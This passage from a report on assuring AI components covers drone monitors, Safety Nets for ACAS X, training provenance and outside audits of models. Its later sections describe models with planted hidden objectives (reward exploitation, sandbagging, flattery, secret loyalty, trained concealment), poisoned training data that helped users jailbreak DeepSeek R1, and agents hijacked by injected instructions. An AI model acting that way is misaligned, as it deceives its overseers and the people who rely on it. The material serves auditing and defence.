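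The fraction c refers only to occasions when the model has already made a dangerous error. A monitor that is right 99.99% of the time in ordinary flight may have a much lower c, because the conditions that confuse the model often confuse the monitor too. Suppose the monitor catches 99.99% of errors with ordinary causes, but one error in a hundred happens in fog, where it catches only half. Then

c = 0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.9949

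and about five dangerous errors get through in every million hours, some 50 times the target. Improving the monitor in clear weather would hardly change this. Even if it caught every error with an ordinary cause, c would only rise to 0.995.

The recovery function limits the result in the same way. If it fails once in every hundred times it is needed, the effective value of c cannot exceed 0.99, however good the monitor is.

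It is also hard to show by testing that c is as high as 0.9999. For 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 dangerous errors in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of operation, about as long as showing directly that the whole system meets its target. A monitor therefore makes the evidence easier to get only if engineers can establish c in some other way. They can feed the monitor artificial errors in simulation, if they can guess what the real errors will look like. They can also prove c from the monitor's design if the monitor is simple enough, which is a strong reason to keep it simple.

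False alarms also cause problems. Suppose the monitor makes one check per second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. That is a false alarm about every 2.8 hours, or 360 for each real error. Each one would make the delivery drone abandon its delivery or, worse, make an unnecessary emergency landing. The designer can loosen the threshold, but this usually lowers c. ASTM tells designers to specify an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent frequent switching between the complex function and the recovery function.

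### A network with a list of its own mistakes

For a few problems, engineers can catch every error. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simplified version of ACAS X, which warns pilots of possible collisions and advises how to avoid them. Its designers calculate the best advice in advance for each combination of distances, speeds and directions, and store it in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less space, but the networks get some entries wrong, and wrong advice could send a pilot towards the other aircraft.

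The researchers, who work at the German Aerospace Center, dealt with the errors as follows:

1. They trained small networks on every entry in the table. They held nothing back for testing, because the networks only had to reproduce this table.
2. They ran the networks on every entry and noted each wrong answer.
3. They stored the right answers to those entries in a second, smaller table.
4. In use, the software looks in the second table first, and uses a network's answer only if it finds nothing there.

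They built one such Safety Net for horizontal advice, such as turning left, and another for vertical advice, such as climbing.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
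| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections, the software gives the right advice for every entry. Each answer took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and ACAS X updates its advice only about once a second. A worse network would need a longer table of corrections, but the system would be just as safe, so the method should work equally well with a network of unknown origin. Engineers would still have to check every entry on the hardware used in flight, because another chip may round numbers differently.

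The memory saving is less impressive than the 4 GiB figure suggests, because that figure describes a larger system than the two in the experiment, which have about 2.2 million and 36.5 million entries. A plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, in both cases less than the Safety Net, and would need no neural network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. The study is stronger evidence that the guarantee works than that these systems need a network.

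The guarantee also applies only to the entries in the table. When an aircraft's speed or distance falls between entries, the software uses the nearest one, whereas the original table-based systems interpolate. An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, covered continuous ranges, but only for a narrow set of encounters. Other researchers have proved particular safety properties of similar networks. The horizontal system in the new study assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard for the real system covers speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full horizontal system would have roughly 10,000 times as many entries.

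These are problems of scale, and better engineering may solve them. The need for a complete table of right answers is a more fundamental problem. The designers of ACAS X calculated its table, but nobody could write one for the drone's detector, because it would need an entry for every picture the camera could take.

### Official advice for industrial plant

Cybersecurity agencies have adopted much of this position for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as dams, water works and power stations. In December 2025, the US agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"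 in these environments. The agencies argue that such models are not reliable enough and can make up plausible but false information.

The advice is voluntary and narrower than a ban on AI. The agencies expect companies to use language models mainly in their business networks. They also note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. The objection to language models is that they are unreliable, so it should weaken if they become reliable enough.

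The rest of the guidance would make sense even then. CISA recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and make sure the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual control. It also prefers a form of plant-wide partitioning in which the plant sends data out to the AI system but the AI system has no standing connection back in.

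The person who has to take over when the AI fails is the weak point. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, and many plants have no better option. But CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They also get less practice as the AI improves. CISA adds that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Where AI controls equipment directly, a problem can also get worse before anyone notices it.

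### When there is nothing simple to check

All the successful examples so far have a simple test: whether a list is in order, whether an aircraft is within its stability margin, or whether the collision advice matches the table. Critics of containment point out that perception has no such test. If the drone's detector finds no person on a patch of grass, the only way to check the result is to find out whether someone is there, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve, so a monitor that could do this reliably would be a better detector than the one it was checking.

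Engineers can check some properties of the model's input and output. An input monitor can reject pictures that are too dark or blurred, or that the drone took from the wrong height. An output monitor can reject a landing patch that is too small, that jumps about from one frame to the next, or that lies in a river according to the map. These checks take little effort and are worth having, but none of them would detect a person in grey clothes lying on grey concrete in a sharp, well-lit picture.

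More ambitious monitors try to detect inputs that the model may not handle reliably, either by estimating the model's uncertainty or by measuring how far a picture differs from the training data. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that naive methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs considerably overlapping scores. Better methods may still fail, according to the National Academies, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the monitor will not flag it. They make a similar point about detecting whether a system is still within its operating conditions. If a car uses a learned vision component to check for fog, errors in that component become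 errors in the check.

I think the critics are right that no simple monitor can turn a perception model into an untrusted component by itself.

 The defenders of containment have three replies, and all of them change something other than the monitor.

One response is to add a different kind of sensor. A thermal camera detects warmth, so it can find the person in grey clothes, and it does not depend on the same light as an ordinary camera. Another is to restrict the operation so that a mistake is less likely to hurt anyone. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project on a cargo drone that flies only over unpopulated areas. If the drone crosses a set boundary, the run-time assurance system ends the flight to keep it from flying over people. The third is to choose a safer action when the system is unsure. In an example from the National Academies, a car that cannot identify an object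 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can.

### Landing the drone

The parcel drone can use all of these, though less easily than a car or a cargo drone. It can't stay away from people, because its customers live in the town, and it can't stop and wait when a motor fails or the battery runs low.

The drone's maker could start by having people survey emergency landing sites in advance, such as fenced fields and flat roofs with no access, and let the drone fly only where it can reach one of them. In an emergency, the detector could rule out a site on the list but never add one. A wrong report of clear ground would then be no worse than having no detector. The drone could also start its landing with five minutes of battery left, which would give it time to descend, look again and move to another site. That would not help after a motor failure. A siren and a parachute would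 help in either case, and neither depends on detecting whether anyone is below.

The detector is now untrusted if the surveyed sites are empty often enough to meet the safety target without it. Any person it spots then adds safety beyond the target. If the maker needs the detector to reach the target, it is still trusted, although less depends on it than before.

Suppose somebody is on the chosen site in one emergency landing out of 20, the detector misses one such person in 100, and the thermal camera misses one in 50 of the people the detector missed. Multiplying these gives one landing on an occupied site in 100,000 emergencies. But on a hot afternoon, more people are outdoors, and the ground may be so warm that they barely show up on a thermal camera. If one emergency in 20 happens on such an afternoon, when half the sites are occupied and the thermal camera misses half the people, the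 overall figure becomes about one in 7,400, which is about 13 times the risk given by the simple multiplication.

Models bought from different suppliers can share a cause of failure that is harder to detect than bad weather. The drone maker might buy a second detector from another supplier and expect the two to make different mistakes. But if both suppliers fine-tuned the same base model from a public hub, the detectors may have the same blind spots, and if someone planted a fault in that base model, both may have inherited it. The suppliers' test results might not reveal this, so the maker would have to know where each model came from.

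## The case for tracing training data and weights to their source

Supporters of tracing think the drone maker should ask for each detector's history before buying it. They hold that nobody should rely on a model for safety unless its origins can be checked. Tests can miss hidden faults, so the record of how a model was built may hold the clearest sign that an attacker planted a fault or that the data introduced one.

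In *AI Integrity*, a policy paper on protecting the AI that the US government uses, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out that security tools can flag an altered line of code, whereas poisoned training data becomes part of what the model has learned. They want auditable records of which data developers used and where it came from. They don't expect the records to be enough, and also recommend secure development systems, tests of the finished model and monitoring during use.

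People use the word "provenance" for three claims that need different evidence:

- The file is unaltered. The detector on the drone is byte for byte the one the supplier tested.
- A particular party made it. The supplier issued the file, not an impostor.
- Particular data and a particular procedure produced it. The supplier trained the detector on the 20,000 aerial photographs it lists, and on nothing else.

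Cheap tools can show who issued a file and that it is unaltered. It is much harder to prove how a model was trained. Learning assurance depends on knowing this, but buyers currently have to rely on the supplier's documents.

### Hashes, signatures and ingredient lists

A cryptographic hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in a model file changes the hash, and with a good hash function, an attacker has no practical way to build a different file with the same hash. The program can hash a model of any size and needs to read the file only once, which takes five minutes for a 300-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second.

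The buyer needs to get the correct hash from somewhere safer than the site hosting the file, because an intruder who can replace a model on a hub can also replace the hash printed next to it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler attack, in which somebody publishes a poisoned copy of a popular model on a site that looks like the original. Comparing hashes would expose the copy, but some users don't know to do this or don't bother.

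Digital signatures help establish who issued a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released the first full version of a signing tool for models in April 2025. A large model often consists of dozens of files, so the tool signs a list of all their hashes to prevent anyone from swapping just one. A valid signature proves that whoever held the key approved those bytes, but the holder may still be careless or dishonest, or may have stolen the key.

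A signature also stops applying when the weights change, even for legitimate reasons such as fine-tuning or converting the model for a particular chip. The base model's signature therefore does not cover the drone's detector. To link the two, the supplier would have to sign a statement giving the hashes of the model it downloaded and the model it delivered, and the drone maker would have to do the same after conversion.

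A bill of materials records what went into a product. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, added entries for machine learning in 2023 and 2024, such as datasets, training settings and licences. Governments are still working out what a bill of materials must contain. In August 2025 CISA published a draft update to the American minimum contents for ordinary software, which added a hash for each component. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have been working on a common version for AI.

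A bill of materials for each detector would have shown the drone maker immediately that the detectors shared a base model. If somebody found a backdoor in that model a year later, the maker would also know which drones to ground. But a bill of materials, like a model card, is written by the supplier, and signing it makes the supplier answerable for its contents but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

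### Why nobody can simply repeat the training

Anyone can check an open-source program by compiling the published source code in a controlled way and comparing the result, bit by bit, with the program the developer distributes. Wheeler's defence against Thompson's compiler attack relies on such reproducible builds. The equivalent for a neural network would be to train it again from the published data and compare the weights. Zingg and colleagues say this rarely works because training a large model costs too much and a second run will almost certainly produce different weights, even if everyone is honest.

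The weights differ because computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, since the format keeps only about seven significant digits. So the order of a sum matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A graphics processor splits each large sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run and with the type and number of chips. A different order can change the sum slightly, so the next update starts from slightly different weights. After many thousands of updates, the weights of two models trained the same way have diverged, so a mismatched hash is not evidence of cheating.

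Developers can reduce the problem by logging the order of the data, the random seeds and the exact software versions, and by choosing routines that always add numbers in the same order. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results from repeating the very beginning of a small training run on the same hardware. An assessor with the right chips might therefore be able to repeat the drone detector's fine-tuning, which could take a few hours. Repeating the base model's training would be much harder, and only a handful of organisations could do this for a leading language model.

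### Proving how somebody trained a model

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify training without repeating all of it, or without trusting the developer. In the table, the figures for zero-knowledge proofs and Training Witnesses come from Liu and Sharma, and the judgements of the other specialised methods come mainly from Zingg and colleagues.

| Method | What it shows | Who can check | Cost and scale so far |
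|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | The declared data and code give these weights | Anyone with the data, the code and matching hardware | As much computing as the original training |
| Attested training | Protected hardware ran the declared code on the declared data | Anyone who has the data, code and weights and trusts the chip maker | Small models and fine-tuning |
| Proof-of-learning | Sampled stretches of training give roughly the recorded results | Someone with the data and enough computing power to rerun them | Costly to record and check, and too fragile to rely on |
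| Verifiable training | The training gives the same weights on other hardware | Someone with the data and a lot of computing power | About 1 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Every update followed the declared rule | Anyone, without seeing the data | Just under a second per update for 10 million weights |
| Training Witnesses | Updates chosen at random followed the declared rule | Anyone with the certificate, the starting state and the final weights | At most 19% more time and 11% more memory for 2 billion weights |

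Attested training uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to resist tampering even by the machine's owner. When the training program starts, the hardware hashes the code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. A user can check the signatures and compare all the hashes with the published files.

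"Trusted" has its security meaning here. The user no longer has to believe the developer, but must believe that the chip maker is honest and that nobody has found a way into the protected area. Zingg and colleagues add that the public gets the full benefit only if the developer publishes the data, code and weights. The drone maker's supplier could instead show them to one assessor under a confidentiality agreement. This method already works for fine-tuning, so it suits the detector better than most of the others, but it would not cover anything that happened before the supplier downloaded the base model.

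In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. Rounding can differ between chips, so the verifier has to allow a small mismatch, and a forger can construct false weights that fall just within that tolerance. Verifiable training tries to prevent this by having the developer calculate with extra precision, round the results at set points and log the borderline cases, so that a verifier with different chips can round the same way. The verifier still has to repeat much of the training.

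Zero-knowledge proofs are the most attractive in principle, because they let a supplier prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing secret inputs such as its photographs. However, they are slow to produce. At one second of proving per update, a run of 100,000 updates on 10 million weights takes about 28 hours to prove. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the same run with 2 billion weights would take about 230 days. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argued in 2026 that such proofs are possible even for the largest models, but Liu and Sharma describe their proposal as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

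### How Training Witnesses works

Liu and Sharma accept a weaker guarantee than a full proof in exchange for speed. They assume that the developer may be malicious and controls the training script, the data and the computer's memory. Their software runs alongside the training and builds a certificate in the following way:

1. It records hashes of the starting weights and of the program that performs one update, together with a random number that the verifier accepts for one attempt only.
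2. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, of the batch of data, and of the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that many training methods keep alongside the weights.
3. The developer's computer performs the update, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
4. Only now does the software calculate, from everything recorded so far, whether to replay this update. In the experiments it replayed 1% of them.
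5. In a replay, it runs the declared update program on the same inputs. It then compares the fingerprint of the weights, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the results of the original update.
6. It signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once. Nobody can then remove or rewrite a record without breaking the chain.

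At the end, the verifier calculates the fingerprint of the finished model and looks for it in the certificate. The order of the steps matters most, because the developer must commit to a result before learning whether the software will check it. Rounding causes little trouble, because a replay covers a single update on the same machine and the differences don't accumulate.

The fingerprint of the weights has to be quick enough to calculate at every update, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a small set of fixed random vectors and hashes the result. If there are l vectors, anyone who wants to change a row without changing the fingerprint has to alter at least l + 1 of its weights.

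The certificate can also show that the developer did not use a particular document. For every run of L consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, the software records

H = x₁a^(L−1) + x₂a^(L−2) + … + x_L (mod p)

where x₁ to x_L are the tokens as numbers, a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. Somebody who wants to know whether the developer trained on a certain document calculates the same values for the document and searches the certificate for them. If none appear, the declared data did not contain that text. The replays then make it risky to have used undeclared data, because an update that did so would give a different result when repeated.

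An exact fingerprint matches only identical text, so it would miss a paraphrase. The drone maker would also need another kind of fingerprint for photographs, because resizing one changes nearly all its pixel values. This makes it harder to prove, for example, that the supplier kept the drone maker's test pictures out of the training set.

#### How much the random checks catch

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. It almost always detected random changes to the weights, as well as training text that had been swapped, added or removed in amounts large enough to poison a model. An older statistical method, which checks for signs that a model has briefly memorised its latest data, could not reliably detect added text.

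The arithmetic behind this is simple. If an update with undeclared data fails whenever the software replays it, and the software replays a fraction p of updates, then k dishonest updates all escape with probability

(1 − p)^k

If the verifier replays 1% of updates, a developer who cheats in 1,000 updates has about one chance in 23,000 of escaping detection. With 250 such updates the chance is 8%, and with one it is 99%. Liu and Sharma spread the tampering evenly over the training, which favours the verifier. Poisoning a model can take as few as 250 documents, and an attacker might try to fit them all into one batch. Such concentrated poisoning might not work, but the published detection rates do not cover it. Replaying more updates would help but would require more computation.

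For one kind of cheating, the mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental results. If a developer changes only the weights, without altering their fingerprint or the optimizer state, a replay can catch the change only through the single weight it compares. If the change affects 1 million of 100 million weights, the chance of catching it at that update is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this by training a model to change its behaviour while keeping the fingerprint constant. The fingerprint revealed every attempt they report, presumably because of tiny rounding errors, since their method would have left the fingerprint unchanged in exact arithmetic. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the fingerprint would reveal every such change.

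The system also depends on a program that runs on the developer's computer and holds secret keys. For speed, Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code, a technique called white-box cryptography, and assume that the developer cannot extract or alter it. They cite an early design of this kind from 2002, which other cryptographers broke in 2004. Their own design may be harder to break. They gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed, but they acknowledge that they did not do a full professional security audit.

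Finally, the software has to run from the first training update, so nobody can produce a certificate for the models already on public hubs. A certificate for fine-tuning also takes the base model as given. Liu and Sharma assume that the starting weights hide nothing important, but the drone maker wants to know whether that is true.

### What a complete history leaves open

In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues concluded that users still have no practical way to verify how developers trained the leading large language models. Training Witnesses, published a month earlier, does not overturn this conclusion, because those models have far more than 2 billion weights. The other objections Zingg and colleagues raised would stand even if every developer could supply a perfect certificate.

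Reviewers cannot inspect published training data the way they inspect open-source software. Programmers write code for other people to read, so a reviewer may notice a hidden function. Someone who spent one minute on each of a billion training documents would need about 8,000 working years, and would still not know what effect any of them had on the weights. Automated searches help with known problems, such as test questions that have leaked into the training data, but Zingg and colleagues consider them inadequate for finding carefully hidden poisoned data.

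An accurate record of training data can therefore include poisoned data without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text later helped users get past the model's safety restrictions. A complete list of R1's training data would have included the repositories. Even if a reviewer had found the text, it would have been hard to prove whether DeepSeek or a stranger had planted it.

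Some developers publish web addresses instead of the data, and whoever controls a page can change it afterwards. Many also train on text that another model generated. Zingg and colleagues mention Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training examples in mathematics and programming consist largely of such text. A model can inherit traits from its teacher model, so the history of its data and weights has to include the teacher, which is often less open.

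Finding a bad document does not repair the model. Quick methods for removing learned material from a language model are unreliable and sometimes only make it harder to detect, so the developer may have to retrain the model. Openness about training data also exposes developers to lawsuits over copyrighted or personal material, and an attacker who knows how a developer filters data can write poisoned documents that pass the filter.

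One proposal would restrict dishonest developers without requiring anyone to read the data. The developer publishes a hash of a large dataset, and a public source of random numbers then determines which parts to train on and in what order. The developer can no longer choose exactly which poisoned examples the model sees, and might have to add more of them, which would make them easier to find. Nobody yet knows how well this would work or how much it would harm the model's performance. The proposal would also need something like Training Witnesses to show that the developer used the selected data.

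These objections apply less to small models. One person could check the supplier's 20,000 aerial photographs in about 56 hours, at ten seconds each, which is a reasonable amount of work for a safety-critical component. The reviewer might well find that every photograph is genuine and correctly labelled, but that the supplier took them all in summer. The detector could then miss people in white coats on snow, even though nobody had tampered with the data. Provenance would let the drone maker find this gap before winter, though it wouldn't make the detector safe. For ordinary safety work, finding such gaps may matter more than catching saboteurs.

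### Trusting the supplier instead

Most buyers ask who made a model instead of tracing its training data and weights. The answer is evidence about the company, since one with a good record, a contract and a reputation to lose has reasons to be careful. But people easily mistake it for evidence about the model.

Official American tests of Chinese models show how a model's security gets confused with its country of origin. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on three DeepSeek models. AI agents running the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents running leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

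The tests support the narrower conclusion that these three models were easy to hijack. An American model with the same weakness would be just as dangerous, and a later Chinese model might not have it. A better argument for excluding Chinese suppliers, which does not depend on these results, is that Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. If tests cannot rule out a hidden backdoor, a buyer has to consider who might have wanted to plant one. That is a sensible reason for caution about a model's origin, but not evidence that any particular model contains a backdoor.

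In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, applied this kind of reasoning to an American company. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and in March the Department formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

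The Department used two laws, which led to two court cases. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers. The courts have reached opposite results:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Against the government, August 2026 | For the government, by two judges to one, September 25, 2026 |
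| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Washington ruling lets the Department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A few days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

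The government argues that it cannot depend on a supplier that might secretly restrict its product. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington ruling, accepted as reasonable the fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Department considered authorised. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the supplier were reason enough. On this view, the Department need not wait until it finds a fault, because a fault in an opaque model might be found too late.

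Anthropic argues that the designation punished it for its refusal and public statements, and violated its constitutional rights. The California court agreed. It called the government's evidence "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that it found "unlawful retaliation". Its judge, Rita Lin, had observed in an earlier ruling that a Department worried about its chain of command could just stop using Claude. In Washington, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in requesting a rehearing, warned that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands.

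Better provenance would have settled little of this, since nobody disputed that Claude came from Anthropic. A hash could show that the weights on a military computer had not changed since the Department tested them, but not whether Anthropic had trained in an undisclosed restriction beforehand or what the next version would do. A training certificate would make undeclared data harder to hide, but somebody would still have to work out how the declared data affected Claude's behaviour.

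A drone maker mainly worries that its supplier will be careless or will change the model without notice. It can prevent unannounced changes by keeping its own copy of the weights and refusing updates it has not tested. To guard against carelessness, it needs someone to examine the supplier's data and training records, which the supplier may be more willing to show to an independent auditor than to a customer.

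## The case for outside audits with access to the model's internals

Supporters of outside audits think that neither the supplier nor the buyer should be the only judge of a model. The supplier knows most about the drone's detector, but loses the sale if it judges the detector to be bad. The drone maker has less reason to overrate the detector, at least until it has designed a drone around it, but can't see how the supplier built it. An auditor who works for neither could see the supplier's records and would have no product to sell. One audit of a popular base model could also serve every company that builds on it.

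They also think that an auditor who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs will miss too much. The evidence for this is more mixed than it looked in 2024 and varies with the kind of model.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into grades, mostly with names from software testing. Black-box access means queries only. White-box access means everything inside the model: the weights, the freedom to fine-tune it, and the activations, which are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes an input. Anything in between is grey-box. They add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the records of how the developer built the model. For the drone's detector, the grades work out roughly like this:

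| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor could find out about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send pictures and read the answers | How often it misses people in the pictures the auditor thought of sending |
| Output probabilities | See how strongly the detector favoured each answer | Which correct answers were nearly wrong |
| Activations and gradients | Watch the layers at work, and calculate which changes to a picture mislead the detector most | Whether a faint change of light or texture makes a person disappear |
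| Fine-tuning | Train it a little further | Whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, with any method and no supervision | How it differs from the public base model |
| Training data and development records | Read the photographs, labels, code and internal test reports | Which conditions the photographs leave out, and which failures the supplier already knew about |

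The grades of access can't be ranked in a single order from least to most. An auditor with a copy of every weight still can't tell who checked the labels, and it is possible to read all the records without ever running the model.

### The 2024 argument against queries alone

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, the few developers who let outsiders test their leading models offered little more than queries and a model card. The paper's main objection is that queries can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none. If the detector misses a person in one realistic picture out of 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 realistic pictures at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure.

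An auditor with the gradients can search instead of sampling. The auditor turns the training step around, keeping the weights fixed and changing the picture x to increase the error ℓ:

x → x + η∇ₓℓ(f(x; w), y)

The other symbols are the same as in training. One calculation gives the best direction in which to change every pixel value. If the detector returns a score, someone limited to queries can estimate these directions by changing one value at a time. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a single step takes about 150,000 queries. Casper and colleagues say that many black-box attacks are inefficient versions of white-box ones. Other black-box attacks work by attacking a similar open model and trying the result on the closed one.

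They suggest looking at the activations for evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor can ask the same questions while posing as a conservative and then as a liberal, and compare the answers, but the model might still slant its answer to a question the auditor didn't ask. If nobody can tell from the activations which kind of user is asking, the model is much less likely to slant its answers to suit the user's politics. They admit that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has thoroughly analyzed a large model.

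An auditor also can't use queries to distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A filter may block a harmful answer but leave the model itself unchanged. This matters to a buyer who plans to use the model without the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead emphasizes black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs more. It also claims that the results of black-box audits are bound to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

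The two papers mostly agree about query access but disagree about how useful further access is, and in 2024 there was little direct evidence on that question.

### Auditors against planted behaviour

Researchers have since tested auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and three found it. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Both results are consistent with the case for deeper access, but four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and players can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

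Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, who recount both games, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can play as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They built four versions of each, which makes 56 models:

- They planted the behaviour by fine-tuning on either conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it.
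- They then taught the model not to confess, either by showing it only good evasions or by showing it evasions to copy and confessions to avoid.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each model and tool.

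| Extra tool | Access it needs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Queries | 30.9% |
| Prefilling: putting the first words of the answer in the model's mouth | Queries, with control of the raw text | 51.6% |
| User sampling: making the model write the user's next message | Queries, with control of the raw text | 53.2% |
| Text completion: making the model continue plain text | Queries, with control of the raw text | 58.0% |
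| Honesty steering: adding a pattern associated with honesty to the activations | Activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and they worked well only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than plain chat.

White-box tools made some models easier to audit and others harder. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit, which had learned only from documents and good evasions. They lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the models that had also learned which confessions to avoid. Honesty steering did the most damage because it made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed those false leads.

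One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into recurring features that people can label. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs on a model that opposed AI regulation, up from 1, because features about regulation helped it work out what to ask. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped with another model, which gave only praise to users from Anthropic. User sampling exposed that behavior in 15 of 16 runs because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

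This counts against the claim that auditors need the model's internals, but it does not refute it. An auditor with white-box access can also use the black-box tools. The best of those tools require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat service may not offer, so "query access" can mean very different levels of access. The agent also often used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve.

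Test models may also be unrepresentative. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model, so that auditing it is no longer like auditing a working product. They retrained 80 published test models with another method, keeping the same hidden rules. In the models that regained the most general ability, the rules also became easier to recover with one white-box tool, the logit lens, which translates activations into words.

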